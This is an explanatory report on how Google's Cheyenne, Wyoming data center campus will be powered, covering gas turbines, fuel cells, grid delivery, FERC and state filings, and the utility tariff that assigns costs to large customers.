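The biggest plant uses two Mitsubishi M501JAC gas turbines. In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burners heat it, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that turn a shaft. The shaft drives the compressor and a generator. A simple-cycle turbine releases the hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses its heat to make steam for a second turbine, which increases power output by roughly half without burning more fuel. The combined-cycle plant converts about 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 35% for a small simple-cycle turbine.

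Tallgrass's units are the permanent core of the supply. Each has a standard rating of about 665 MW but will deliver about 580 MW in Cheyenne's thin air. According to Measured AI, major components were due to start arriving in July 2026, two months after Mitsubishi announced the order. Turbines of this size take longer than that to build, so someone must have reserved the units much earlier.

That reservation removes one of the largest risks to the schedule. *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google* (Patel, 2026) reports that by July, AEP had already lined up about 13 GW of gas turbines to install through 2031. When a large utility books turbines five years ahead, a developer that starts looking now may not receive any this decade.

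Construction can still cause delays. Besides gas turbines, a combined-cycle plant needs boilers, steam turbines, transformers and miles of high-pressure pipe, and building one commonly takes about three years. Earthmoving had begun by June 2026, which suggests completion around mid-2029. Tallgrass expects its workforce to peak in early 2028, which is consistent with a finish at least several months later. Either date falls within Google's ramp to 2030 but would be too late to help the first building.

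Financing was also unsettled in the summer. Tallgrass asked FERC to rule on a regulatory waiver by September 1 so that it could start raising money that month, but told the agency that the generation configuration was "not yet final and may change". Lenders usually want to know which machines they are financing, so a late change to the fleet could delay both the loans and construction.

Tallgrass puts its investment at more than $7 billion. Dividing that by the 1.16 GW of the two large units gives over $6,000 per kilowatt, at least twice what American utilities were typically quoting for combined-cycle plants in 2025. The investment almost certainly also covers other equipment, including the smaller turbines and the large substation on the site.

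### The smaller turbines

Google's first building needs power before the large units are ready, so Tallgrass plans to supply it with dozens of smaller turbines. Many of these are aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators. They are light and heat up quickly, so they can go from standstill to full power in about ten minutes. A combined-cycle unit can take hours to start from cold because the thick metal of its boiler and steam turbine has to warm slowly to avoid cracking.

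Aeroderivative turbines are also quick to install because most of the assembly and testing happens at the factory. Some models, such as GE Vernova's TM2500, arrive on trailers. The main drawback of aeroderivative turbines is fuel use, since a small turbine at 35% efficiency burns nearly 60% more gas per kilowatt-hour than the combined-cycle plant.

The temporary turbines will power the first buildings and later act as backup. Tallgrass also plans permanent turbines, which are meant to run regularly, adding to the large units' output and covering for them during outages. Together, both sets should let Google open buildings before Tallgrass finishes the main plant.

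In July, Tallgrass proposed a change that would bring in 24 Mitsubishi FT8 turbines, the same number as the temporary turbines in its existing plan. An FT8 produces about 30 MW under standard conditions, so 24 would produce about 720 MW at sea level and perhaps 580 MW at Cheyenne's elevation. One building drawing 450 MW needs about 520 MW of capacity under the LPCS tariff. If the FT8s are the temporary turbines, they could power the first building with a little capacity to spare, but not the second as well.

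### The machines in the air permit

Anyone building a gas plant of this size in Wyoming needs an air permit from the state, which lists the machines the owner may install. The permit of July 2, 2026 authorizes:

- two M501JAC combined-cycle turbines
- 16 permanent simple-cycle turbines
- 24 temporary simple-cycle turbines
- fuel cells with a total capacity of up to 900 MW

On July 21, less than three weeks later, Tallgrass applied to change the turbines. The amended list would contain 56:

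- the same two M501JAC turbines
- 30 Baker Hughes NovaLT16 turbines
- 24 Mitsubishi FT8 turbines

The FT8 is adapted from an aircraft engine, while the NovaLT16 is a small industrial turbine of about 17 MW designed for use on the ground. Most of the smaller turbines in the July permit are GE machines, but the amendment includes no GE machines.

Measured AI connects the change to Google's smaller campus. The timing fits, but Black Hills kept describing a 1.8-GW load, so Google's need for power had apparently not fallen. Turbine availability may be a better explanation. The smaller turbines in the July permit average about 36 MW each under standard conditions, and those in the amendment average about 23 MW. A developer that could not get enough of one model in time would have good reason to order more but smaller machines from other makers.

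The amendment's capacity figures are puzzling. Subtracting the large units from the totals leaves 1.25 GW of smaller turbines under standard conditions but only 0.67 GW at the site, a loss of 46%. The large units lose 13%, and altitude should not reduce the smaller turbines' output by much more than a fifth. The site figure probably leaves out some of the smaller turbines or assumes that they never all run at once, so the proposed fleet may be able to produce more than the 1.83 GW total.

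The state had not issued the amendment by August. Without it, Tallgrass would have to keep to the July list. Both lists include the two large units, so a delay matters much less for them than for the small turbines, which have to run first.

### AEP's fuel cells

AEP's 702-MW plant will use solid-oxide fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer. Each cell contains a thin layer of ceramic, the "solid oxide", with air on one side and fuel on the other. At several hundred degrees Celsius, the process works as follows:

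1. Heat and steam break the natural gas down into hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
2. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes electrically charged.
3. The charged oxygen moves through the ceramic to the fuel side, where it combines with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to form water and carbon dioxide.
4. This reaction releases the electrons. They cannot pass through the ceramic, so they return to the air side through an outside circuit, and that flow is the electric current.

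One cell produces less than a volt, so Bloom stacks many of them. Power electronics convert the cells' direct current into the alternating current the grid uses. Each Bloom unit produces roughly 300 kilowatts, so AEP needs more than 2,000 of them. They will fill three yards on 86.8 acres that AEP leases from Tallgrass.

The small units make the plant reliable, because a fault in one removes only a tiny share of the output. AEP can also switch them on in groups as contractors finish each yard. Fuel cells convert about half the energy in the gas into electricity, which is close to the efficiency of the combined-cycle plant. They suit a data center's steady load because they work best at constant output. Their stacks wear out and typically have to be replaced after about five years, so AEP will probably replace them several times during its 20-year contract with Google.

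AEP began buying fuel cells before it had a customer in Wyoming. AEP (2024) announced an agreement to buy up to 1 GW for data centers that needed power quickly while utilities expanded the grid. The firm order was for only 100 MW, and Utility Dive reported at the time that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies questioned whether AEP would buy the full amount. In January 2026, AEP used its option to buy a large part of the rest for about $2.65 billion, according to Reuters, and signed a conditional contract to sell the output of a plant near Cheyenne.

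AEP now expects to spend about $4 billion, or roughly $5,700 per kilowatt. The January purchase accounts for about two-thirds of that. The rest has to cover site work, electrical equipment and installation, and it is unclear whether it also covers the planned carbon capture.

Construction was due to begin in 2026, with full capacity by the end of 2028, according to ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026). That schedule leaves no room for delay, because AEP must have the cells "installed and ready to go by the end of 2028" to qualify for the federal investment tax credit, according to Measured AI. The deadline probably goes back to the 2024 order, since an older version of the credit required construction to begin by the end of that year, and the tax authorities normally allow four more years to finish.

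The credit is usually 30% of the eligible cost, so it could be worth up to $1.2 billion on a $4 billion plant. If AEP can claim it separately for each group of fuel cells, a short delay would lose it the credit only on the late groups, but if the whole plant has to be ready on time, AEP could lose the entire credit over a delay of a few weeks.

Bloom's other customers add to the risk because their orders compete with AEP's for factory output and experienced installers. ServerNews reports that Oracle expanded its agreement with Bloom from 1.2 GW to 2.8 GW, with installation continuing into 2027. However, AEP has had a supply agreement since 2024.

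During the summer there was also some risk that Google would have the cells installed at another site, which it could do if the Cheyenne project did not advance. AEP's contract has a decision milestone in December 2026. A move looks unlikely after the October agreements and Google's November announcement, which included the fuel cell plant.

### Why build different kinds of plant

If time did not matter, a developer would probably rely mostly on combined-cycle units, with enough spares to cover breakdowns, because these units use the least gas and should cost less per kilowatt than the fuel cells. But Google wants power from 2027 or early 2028, and the large units may not be ready until 2029.

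For Google, waiting would cost far more than the extra fuel. Suppose small turbines supply a 450-MW building for a full year. At a gas price of $3 per million British thermal units, they would burn about $40 million more fuel than the combined-cycle plant would for the same electricity. That building could hold around 250,000 AI chips, worth $7.5 billion at $30,000 each. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes $1.5 billion. (Google could also delay buying the chips, but it would then lose a year of the computing they provide.)

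The same reasoning helps explain why AEP can find a buyer for power from fuel cells that cost $5,700 per kilowatt. Fuel cells come from different factories than large turbines, so a developer can buy them without joining the turbine queue. AEP is taking the same approach elsewhere with a deal for linear generators, another kind of small, factory-built machine that can run on gas (Howland, 2026, *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW of Mainspring linear*).

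Buying from several suppliers also keeps one late delivery from stopping the whole project. If the fuel cells are late, the small turbines can still run. If the small turbines are late, the grid could supply part of the first building, provided Black Hills has the capacity by then. A delay to the large units would be the hardest to cover, because everything else in the table above supplies only about 1.53 GW when running, enough for three of the four buildings.

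### Black Hills' own gas plants

Less is publicly known about the plants that Black Hills will own than about the rest of the generation. The company plans to spend $1.8 billion on new gas-fired plants, but the reports by Pattanaik and Williams don't give their capacity in megawatts. In August, Evans, the company's chief executive, said it was not ready to announce a figure. Without one, nobody can calculate the actual cost per kilowatt.

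Lange II, another Black Hills project, is a South Dakota plant with six gas engines, a capacity of 99 MW and an estimated cost of $280 million, according to Black Hills Corp. That is about $2,830 per kilowatt. At the same price, $1.8 billion would buy about 640 MW, close to the 590 MW of grid service. The new plants may therefore be what allows Black Hills to offer that service.

| Project | Cost | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
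|---|---|---|---|
| Lange II gas engines | $280 million | 99 MW | $2,830 |
| Black Hills' plants for Google, if they total 590 MW | $1.8 billion | 590 MW | $3,050 |
| Cheyenne Power Hub, all turbines in the July permit | over $7 billion | 2.20 GW | over $3,180 |
| AEP's fuel cells | $4 billion | 702 MW | $5,700 |

The comparison is only approximate. Black Hills planned to start building Lange II in 2025, and equipment prices have been rising. Six engines would also normally cost more per kilowatt than one big turbine. Black Hills' budget would cover only about 510 MW at $3,500 per kilowatt, or 720 MW at $2,500.

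The wording of the split also suggests that these plants belong with the grid service. Black Hills distinguishes between resources it contracts for and plants it owns, so its own plants would not normally count toward the 2.1 GW of contracted resources. If so, they are in addition to the turbines in Tallgrass's permit, and Black Hills will need a site, an air permit and a gas connection for them. Alternatively, Black Hills may own some of the machines at the Cheyenne Power Hub. The portfolio would then include less new generation, and more of the grid service would have to come from existing plants and market purchases.

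Black Hills has started on the equipment, using advances that Google paid under the April reservation agreement. The type of machine and the completion date are not public. The plant's final contract dates from October 2026, so starting up before 2028 would be fast, and these units are more likely to help power the later buildings.

### Google's batteries

The campus plans include a battery bank, whose size is not public, on Google's side of the meter. Batteries can respond within a fraction of a second, so they can smooth the rapid swings in an AI data center's load and cover the first minutes after a generator fails.

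If one large unit stops without warning, the site loses 580 MW at once, and an aeroderivative turbine takes about ten minutes to replace part of that. Covering the whole loss for ten minutes would take about 97 megawatt-hours of stored energy (580 MW × 1/6 hour). That is modest for a modern battery installation, but the power electronics would have to handle all 580 MW. A grid connection backed by enough spare capacity would reduce the battery storage Google needs.

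Google may need backup generators as well as batteries. According to Measured AI, the LPCS tariff has required customers to own backup generation on their sites since 2024, but Google will generate no power on its campus. Batteries might satisfy the requirement if regulators accept storage as generation. Otherwise Google will need its own generators, as most data centers have, or an exception in its contract.

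### The gas pipeline

The gas for the Cheyenne Power Hub will come from Tallgrass's Rockies Express Pipeline, which runs 1,700 miles from northwestern Colorado and crosses the southeastern corner of Wyoming near the campus. Tallgrass is connecting the pipeline to the campus with a lateral, or branch pipeline, 7.2 miles long and 36 inches wide. The lateral costs $57.3 million, less than 1% of what Tallgrass is investing in power.

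The lateral can deliver 419,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is a million British thermal units, so this is equivalent to a continuous flow of about 5.1 GW of heat. The plants turn only part of that into electricity:

- The two large units at full power need about 2.1 GW of heat, assuming 55% efficiency.
- The fuel cells need about 1.4 GW, assuming 50%.
- The remaining 1.6 GW could run about 560 MW of small turbines, assuming 35%.

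That is enough for the 2.1 GW of contracted resources, with some to spare, but not enough to run every turbine in the July permit and 702 MW of fuel cells at once, which would take about 6.5 GW of heat. Tallgrass therefore probably does not intend to run them all together. The small turbines can supply the early load without straining the pipeline because the large units will not yet be using gas.

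The lateral is unlikely to cause a delay. Tallgrass began building it on March 2, 2026, and by July crews were laying out and boring pipe and finishing the concrete at the meter station. If it did run late, every plant at the hub would have to wait or find another source of gas.

The same dependence continues after construction. Turbines and fuel cells rarely fail for the same reason, but a break in the lateral would stop both once the gas left in the pipe ran out, unless the turbines can burn a stored fuel such as diesel, as the engines at Lange II can. Google would then have its batteries, any backup generators of its own and up to 590 MW from the grid, about a third of its full load. That much grid power might not be available if Black Hills' new gas plants depend on the same lateral.

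## How the power is sold and delivered to Google

Cheyenne Light will buy the electricity that the Cheyenne Power Hub produces and resell it to Google, even though the plants and the data center are next to each other. Tallgrass described this arrangement to FERC in July 2026, when its subsidiary Cheyenne Power Hub, LLC asked the agency to waive some of its rules. Most of the public detail on delivery comes from Measured AI, which quotes the filing.

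### From generator to server

A megawatt-hour from one of the large gas units takes this route:

1. It leaves the plant at 230,000 volts (230 kV) on a line about 1,000 feet long. The line from the fuel cells is about the same length, and the one from the second gas plant is about 2,000 feet.
2. All of these lines end at a substation that Tallgrass owns on the northern edge of the hub. On this site, ownership of the electricity passes to Cheyenne Light.
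3. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage to 34.5 kV.
4. About twenty lines, each 1.5 miles long, carry the electricity to the campus, where Cheyenne Light sells it to Google at retail.
5. Google's own equipment lowers the voltage again and feeds the servers and the cooling.

At full load, each of the twenty lines would carry about 90 MW if they share the load equally. For the same power, a line at 34.5 kV carries almost seven times the current of a line at 230 kV, so the same wire would lose about 44 times as much energy to heat. This loss is tolerable over 1.5 miles. Roughly 80 to 90% of the energy Google buys reaches the computing equipment, and the rest goes to cooling and electrical losses.

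Google pays Cheyenne Light a retail bill for its power. Cheyenne Light pays the plants' owners for their output, except when the power comes from Black Hills' own plants, where no purchase is needed. The owners pay for gas and maintenance and repay their loans. The combined-cycle plant burns about 6.2 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, which would cost about $19 at $3 per million Btu.

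Tallgrass earns money from this chain by selling power, carrying the gas in its pipeline, and leasing AEP the land for the fuel cells. The prices at each step are not public.

### Why "bring your own power" is the wrong description

At the county hearing in January 2026, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, Matt Field, called the power plan "BYOP, bring your own power". The air permit application described the plant as "a behind-the-meter power generation facility". Both phrases imply that the data center takes power directly from its own generators and buys little or nothing from the utility.

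According to the FERC filing, the generators will sell all their output to Black Hills Energy in all three phases of the project, and the utility will then serve the data center through a retail sale. So every generator at the hub is on the utility's side of the meter that measures Google's purchases. Only Google's batteries, and any backup generators it installs, will be on Google's side.

If the data center uses 1,800 megawatt-hours in an hour when the hub produces 1,700, Google will buy all 1,800 from the utility. It would buy only the remaining 100 if the generation were behind the meter.

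The air permit application can still be right about the physical layout. An air regulator needs to know what the plant burns and where the exhaust goes, and neither depends on who owns the electricity. The plant does supply a neighbor over private lines, and most of its power will never reach the public grid. The FERC filing is the better source for the commercial terms because it is more recent and FERC regulates wholesale sales. In its August petition to Wyoming regulators, Google likewise said it "will purchase electricity from the Company and become a large-load customer".

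Cheyenne Light could have accepted generation behind the meter. Wes Ashton, a Black Hills vice president, told Jean that negotiations under the LPCS tariff can lead to behind-the-meter generation or to purchases on the open market. Schlachter also says Black Hills is seeing many proposals for behind-the-meter campuses. But Google would probably have had to own the plants. States generally give a utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area, so Tallgrass might have become a regulated utility itself if it had sold directly to Google. It avoids that problem by selling to Cheyenne Light.

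### What Google gains and gives up

Google avoids investing in the power plants. Its partners plan to invest about $12.8 billion and have to obtain the permits, build the plants and run them. Google also gets a grid connection from the start and one supplier for its whole load. If a plant fails, Cheyenne Light can replace its power from other sources and sell it to Google under the same arrangement.

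This fits Google's preference for data centers connected to the grid, which Amanda Peterson Corio, its head of data center energy, stated in November 2025. She said Google would explore on-site generation where the rules allowed, while working to connect those plants to the grid too. But Google does not always avoid owning power plants. In March 2026 it bought Intersect Power, which builds power plants alongside data centers, in a deal that valued the developer at $5.9 billion.

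The arrangement probably makes the power plants more expensive to finance, because Google can borrow at lower interest rates than its partners, whose owners also expect a profit. With $12.8 billion of plants, each percentage point by which the partners' financing costs exceed Google's adds $128 million a year, or roughly $10 per megawatt-hour at the data center's likely use.

Google also gives up some control. If it owned the plants, it could decide when to run each one, sell the surplus and keep them after 2048. Instead, it depends on contracts with several companies and on a tariff that Wyoming regulators can change. It still bears some of the plants' financial risk because it has promised AEP long-term payments for the fuel cells.

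### The FERC waiver

Measured AI reports that the waiver concerns Tallgrass's substation and the lines that connect the plants to it, which suggests that it is a waiver of FERC's open-access rules. Those rules normally require a company that owns high-voltage lines to publish terms on which any generator can use them, so that it can't shut out competitors. FERC often waives this requirement for short private lines that only connect a plant to the grid. Tallgrass's request is less routine because AEP, a separate company, will send its power through the same substation.

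Tallgrass also told FERC that it would soon apply for permission to sell at market-based rates. A wholesale seller needs this permission to charge a price negotiated with the buyer. Without it, the seller would have to justify its price to FERC based on its costs.

It is unclear how FERC ruled on the waiver, which Tallgrass wanted by September 1. The October agreements and Google's November announcement suggest that FERC had not blocked the plan, but only weakly, because companies often sign contracts that depend on later approvals. A refusal would more likely have delayed the project than ended it, because Tallgrass could have published open-access terms or sold the substation to Cheyenne Light, which already operates under such rules.

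### The 600 MW limit

The hub's grid connection will let "only 600 MW" flow from the generators onto Cheyenne Light's transmission system. This limit applies only to the surplus, because Google's power leaves the substation on the 34.5 kV lines and never enters that system. The limit does not restrict how much power the utility can buy.

The limit will matter most while Google is still filling its buildings. Suppose two buildings draw 900 MW when both large gas units and the fuel cells are ready. Those plants could produce 1,862 MW, 962 MW more than Google needs. Cheyenne Light could send 600 MW to the grid, and the remaining 362 MW of capacity would be idle. Once Google draws 1.8 GW, the same plants will have only about 60 MW to spare.

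Even 600 MW exceeds the 439 MW peak that Howland reports for all of Cheyenne Light's customers, so much of a full export would have to travel on to other utilities. A higher limit would probably have required new long-distance lines, which take years to study and build. Since Cheyenne Light will own the electricity, it would presumably make any surplus sales. Whether Google would get a share of the proceeds is not public.

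The limit would also complicate an emergency in which the whole campus disconnected at full load. The plants would suddenly be producing 1.8 GW with no customer, and the grid connection could take only a third of it, so automatic controls would have to cut at least 1.2 GW of generation within seconds. A similar sudden loss of demand occurred in July 2024, when a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centers drawing about 1.5 GW to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once.

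### The Robinson Substation

Two half-mile lines will connect Tallgrass's substation to the Robinson Substation, which Black Hills will own. Robinson is a switching station that joins 230 kV lines without changing their voltage. It was approved in May 2026, and Google is paying the cost of about $20.5 million.

That is a low price for a grid connection of this size, at about $34 per kilowatt of the 600 MW limit. The plants cost thousands of dollars per kilowatt. The connection is cheap because the hub is close to existing lines and because most of the power will never pass through it.

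Robinson will have places for ten lines, six of them reserved for future use. Two of the other four are for lines to the hub, and the remaining two are presumably for lines to Black Hills' existing network. The spare places would make it easier to expand the campus or connect other customers.

### When a plant fails

Williams reports grid service of up to 590 MW. This power would come in through Robinson, while the 600 MW limit applies to surplus power flowing out. The two figures are close enough that both may reflect how much the connection can carry with one of its two lines out of service.

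The grid service is just enough to replace one large gas unit until Tallgrass starts its smaller turbines. If the entire fuel cell plant failed, the loss of 702 MW would be more than the grid alone could cover, and the smaller turbines would have to supply at least 112 MW. However, the plant's many separate units are unlikely to fail together.

A fault at Tallgrass's substation could be worse than the loss of any one plant, because the gas units, the fuel cells and the grid all supply Google through it. Engineers normally divide such a substation into sections so that a fault in one does not shut down the rest. If the whole substation went out of service, Google would have only its batteries and backup generators.

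Black Hills Energy correctly describes the backup generation that the LPCS tariff requires as "behind the meter." According to Schlachter, the company is also considering using such generators as an emergency resource for the wider grid. When power was short, a data center would start its generators and draw less from the utility. Whether Google has agreed to this is not public.

Cheyenne Light would have to buy or produce the replacement power, and the cost-causation principle behind the tariff suggests that Google would pay for it. Contracts with plant owners usually include penalties for poor reliability, which could cover part of the cost.

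### AEP's fuel cell contract

AEP made its main commitments on January 4, 2026. Its subsidiary signed an unconditional $2.65 billion order for fuel cells, according to Benzinga's *Reported Earlier* (2026), and a 20-year contract to sell all of the plant's output to an unnamed customer. The sales contract was conditional, and AEP expected to meet the conditions by the second quarter, Reuters reported. AEP therefore had to buy the cells whether or not the sale went ahead.

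Two further terms reduce that risk:

- **Return:** If the deal fails, AEP can make Google take the cells for what they cost plus about 10%, according to AEP's chief financial officer. On the January order alone, Google would pay about $2.9 billion.
- **Relocation:** If the Cheyenne site does not advance, Google can have the cells installed at another location, which "could be anywhere in the U.S."

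AEP would therefore have lost little if the Cheyenne project had collapsed. Google would have had to find another use for the cells or buy them at a premium. It is unclear which right would take priority if Google wanted to move the cells and AEP wanted to return them.

In June, the month Crusoe's exit became public, the parties extended the deadline for meeting the conditions but kept a separate decision date in December 2026.

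*Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the contract as take-or-pay, so Google pays whether or not it uses the power. The price is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from the plant's cost. Recovering $4 billion over 20 years with an 8% return takes about $407 million a year, or about $74 per megawatt-hour if the plant runs at 90% of its capacity. Gas at $3 per million British thermal units adds about $20 per megawatt-hour, and maintenance would add more. The federal tax credit could lower the price considerably. If Google left the campus idle for a year, it would probably still owe most of the fixed part of the price.

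### One output, two buyers

AEP has agreed to sell the fuel cells' entire output to Google, but according to the FERC filing, that output goes to Cheyenne Light. Measured AI reconciles the two by treating the Google contract as a commercial arrangement on top of the physical sale to Cheyenne Light. There are two common ways to structure such an arrangement.

One is a financial contract. AEP sells the electricity to Cheyenne Light, and Google guarantees AEP a fixed price. If the utility pays less than the fixed price, Google pays AEP the difference, and if it pays more, AEP pays Google. Here is how that would work with a fixed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, assuming that Cheyenne Light charges Google what it paid for the electricity:

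| Per megawatt-hour | Utility pays AEP $40 | Utility pays AEP $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement between Google and AEP | Google pays $60 | AEP pays $20 |
| AEP receives in total | $100 | $100 |
| Google pays Cheyenne Light for the electricity | $40 | $120 |
| Google pays in total | $100 | $100 |

Cheyenne Light would charge extra for delivery and other services. Under the other method, Cheyenne Light would take over the purchase, pay AEP the price that Google had negotiated, and add the same amount to Google's bill. The two methods can cost Google the same, but the second puts more risk on Cheyenne Light, which would owe AEP the full price and depend on Google to reimburse it. Which method the parties chose is not public.

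### What the autumn announcements settled

The October agreements settled who will supply Google, but they are less clear about who will buy the hub's power wholesale. According to Williams, Black Hills will "manage" about 2.1 GW of contracted resources through a "private microgrid", a local network that connects generators and customers. This fits the hub's layout, but a company can manage a plant's output without buying it, so the July filing remains the best evidence that Cheyenne Light will buy everything the hub produces.

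The fuel cell contract also looks much firmer than it did in the summer. *AEP to invest $4bn in 702MW fuel cell project for Google* (Mishra, 2026) reports that a 20-year power purchase agreement with Google backs the project. In January, AEP had not named its customer. The contract would also end in 2048, the same year as Google's agreements with Black Hills, if it starts when the plant reaches full capacity at the end of 2028.

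Google's carbon capture plan, announced in November, also makes the cells harder to move from Cheyenne, because a storage site in eastern Wyoming is to take most of the plant's carbon dioxide. Moving them would require replacement power for Cheyenne and, to keep the capture plan, another storage site.

It is unclear whether the parties have met all the conditions in AEP's contract, or whether the October agreements replaced the December decision date. If the date still applies, the decision may be a formality. But AEP is already committed to buying the cells, so its return right could matter until the conditions are met.

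## Who pays, and what protects other customers

Under the LPCS tariff for very large customers, Google must pay the costs that Cheyenne Light takes on to serve it, which keeps those costs out of other customers' rates. This protection is strong while Google stays and pays its bills, but if Google leaves early, other customers depend mainly on a contract they cannot read.

### How Microsoft's data center led to the tariff

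About ten years ago, Microsoft needed more electricity for its growing data center in Cheyenne. Cheyenne Light could have built a power plant, but that would have raised costs for all its customers. According to Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service Tariff* (2020), Microsoft instead let Cheyenne Light call on its rarely used backup generators when demand was high, so the utility could put off building a plant. In return, the utility bought power for Microsoft on the wholesale market.

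Cheyenne Light filed the tariff on October 1, 2015. In April 2016 the Wyoming Public Service Commission suspended the proposed rates for another three months to investigate them (*Suspension Order*, 2016). Microsoft told the commissioners that its plans in Cheyenne depended on the tariff, and they approved it that July. In their order, quoted by Measured AI, they noted that the new load could nearly double the utility's existing load. The commissioners called the tariff "the beginning of a controlled experiment" and said they would continue to supervise it. Google's arrival greatly increases the load served under the tariff.

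### Who qualifies, and what they pay

A customer needs about 18 MW of load to use the LPCS tariff. Under the current text, Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2025), at least 13 MW must stay on an ordinary industrial rate, and the customer can put another 5 MW or more on LPCS. The company's summaries usually mention only the 13 MW.

Google's payments for that first 13 MW help cover the cost of the utility's existing plants, as any factory's payments do, but the contribution would be small because 13 MW is less than 1% of Google's 1.8 GW. At April 2024 industrial rates, a steady 13 MW load costs about $8 million to $9 million a year. The utility may ask a new customer to put more than the minimum on the ordinary rate.

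The rest of the load gets no share of the utility's existing plants. The customer has to supply or pay for its own capacity, with a 15% margin. It then negotiates a price with the utility, and either side can decline to negotiate. The utility files the contract confidentially with the commission before it sends the first bill.

| Charge | How the utility sets it |
|---|---|
| Energy and capacity | The actual cost of what it buys or generates for the customer |
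| Transmission | The customer's own facilities, plus a share of the common grid in proportion to load |
| Distribution | A rate per kilowatt-hour for local lines, where the customer uses them |
| Administration | A rate per kilowatt of peak load for staff and offices |
| Microgrid management fee | Negotiated, starting from the profit the utility would have made on a plant of its own |

The management fee compensates the utility for the return it misses when a customer gets power from somewhere else. The tariff works through an example with a 37-MW plant that costs $56.7 million. The profit on that plant, plus the income tax on the profit, averages $6.01 a month for each kilowatt over 15 years. The two sides then negotiate from there. (The fee's name may also explain why one report of the October agreements mentions a "private microgrid".)

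In an ordinary rate case, a utility sorts its customers into classes, such as households and factories, and divides its total costs among the classes. The tariff excludes LPCS customers from that division and assigns costs to each of them individually. If Black Hills builds a gas plant for Google, the cost should therefore appear only on Google's bill.

Other rules deal with less obvious ways of shifting costs. For example, if the utility makes two purchases at the same time for the same hour, one at $30 per megawatt-hour and one at $50, ordinary customers get the $30 power and the data centers get the rest. This rule doesn't cover purchases made at different times, so cheap power bought under a long-term contract could still go to a data center.

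A customer that wants to move load from the LPCS tariff to ordinary rates must give four years' notice, unless the utility can manage the move sooner. Without that rule, Google could give up its own supply when gas became expensive and claim a share of the older plants' output. The notice gives the utility time to find more capacity, but the customer can still move. If Google moved its whole load to ordinary rates, other customers would share the cost of supplying it, unless Google's contract prevented this.

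Moves from ordinary rates to the LPCS tariff are also limited. Today's ordinary rates are based on a peak demand of 215 MW from the customers who pay them. If a large factory moved 20 MW of that demand to the LPCS tariff, the remaining customers would have to cover the fixed costs it had helped pay. The utility allows such moves only to the extent that new load has pushed the ordinary peak above 215 MW.

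The tariff also allows the utility to sell a customer's surplus power "for the Customer" and charge the customer for the selling costs. This wording suggests that Google, not Cheyenne's households, would receive most of the proceeds.

### The proposed transmission charge

On June 19, 2026, Cheyenne Light asked the commission to approve a new charge, the Large Customer Transmission Cost Adjustment Mechanism (LCTCAM). It would apply to LPCS customers and to any other customer with dedicated transmission facilities of 25 MW or more. According to Measured AI, these customers would pay the full cost of new transmission equipment built for them, plus their share of the common grid.

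Large customers already pay for much of their own equipment. In March the utility applied to build a substation and other equipment for Microsoft's expansion, and Microsoft is to pay the $39 million cost, according to New Project Media's *Microsoft to pay for new transmission infrastructure to serve data center expansion*. Google is paying for the Robinson Substation. The proposal would turn this practice into a standing charge and add terms for customers whose plans change:

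- Each large customer gives a ten-year forecast of its demand. The forecast is binding, and the customer can raise it but not lower it.
- A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee.
- The customer provides collateral, so that the utility can collect even if the customer refuses or is unable to pay.
- The utility earns a return on its investment during construction. Normally it waits until the equipment is in service.

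The binding forecast matters most if a data center's power use grows more slowly than forecast. If Google forecast 1,800 MW for 2030 but drew only 900 MW, it would presumably still pay for the transmission capacity it had forecast. Under a charge based only on actual use, it would pay for half of that capacity, and the utility would have to recover the rest of the cost elsewhere.

A federal rule protects the other utilities that use Cheyenne Light's lines. Since 2025, the formula for Cheyenne Light's wholesale transmission rates has excluded equipment assigned to a large retail customer. The exclusion covered $78.8 million of equipment in its first year.

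#### Google's share of the common grid

The larger effect on household bills may come from how the utility divides the cost of the shared grid. It divides that cost by load, and it is unclear how much of Google's load it will count. Most of Google's power will bypass the shared grid, but Google will depend on that grid for up to 590 MW when a plant fails.

As an illustration, suppose the common grid costs $50 million a year, the other customers draw 439 MW, and no other utility shares the cost:

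| Google load that counts | Google pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million |
| 590 MW, the grid service | $29 million | $21 million |
| 1,800 MW, the full load | $40 million | $10 million |

Google's arrival could therefore lower other customers' bills considerably, even if the utility shifts no costs in Google's favor. Most of that benefit would disappear if Google persuaded the commission that it hardly uses the shared grid.

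#### The parties and the commission

Microsoft and Google have intervened in the case, which gives them the right to present evidence and question witnesses. Microsoft has the most immediate interest because it already pays for transmission. Its interests may differ from Google's, since Microsoft pays a smaller share of the common grid's costs when more of Google's load is counted.

Dyno Nobel, which makes explosives, and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel, two industrial customers that took part in the 2016 case, are taking part again, with consultants. A large factory could meet the 25-MW threshold, which would give them their own reason to examine the proposal. Wyoming's Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents the public in utility cases, was also reviewing it. None of the parties had taken a position on the merits by August.

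It is also unclear whether the commission has ruled. Cheyenne Light wanted a decision by September 1 so that the charge could begin on January 1, 2027. The October agreements don't show whether it has, because Google could have accepted similar terms in its contract even if the commission had not approved them for everyone.

### If Google leaves a half-paid plant

A power plant is a bigger risk to other customers than a substation because it costs much more. In an example with invented numbers, Black Hills builds a $1 billion plant for Google, which agrees to pay it off in equal parts over 20 years. Google leaves after ten years, with $500 million still unpaid. The utility can sell the plant for only $200 million, which leaves a $300 million shortfall.

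| | Without an exit fee | With an exit fee for the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid balance | $500 million | $500 million |
| Sale of the plant | $200 million | $200 million |
| Google pays on leaving | $0 | $300 million |
| Loss that remains | $300 million | $0 |

Without the fee, the commission would have to decide who bears the $300 million loss. Under the LPCS tariff, it would have good reason to leave the loss with Black Hills' shareholders, since the plant's costs never belonged in ordinary rates. But the commission would also need the utility to stay financially healthy enough to borrow money and maintain its lines, so it might pass some of the loss on to customers.

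Cheyenne Light has few customers to share such a loss. It had about 41,000 in the 2010s, so a $300 million loss would average about $7,300 per customer before interest. Businesses would pay more than the average and households less.

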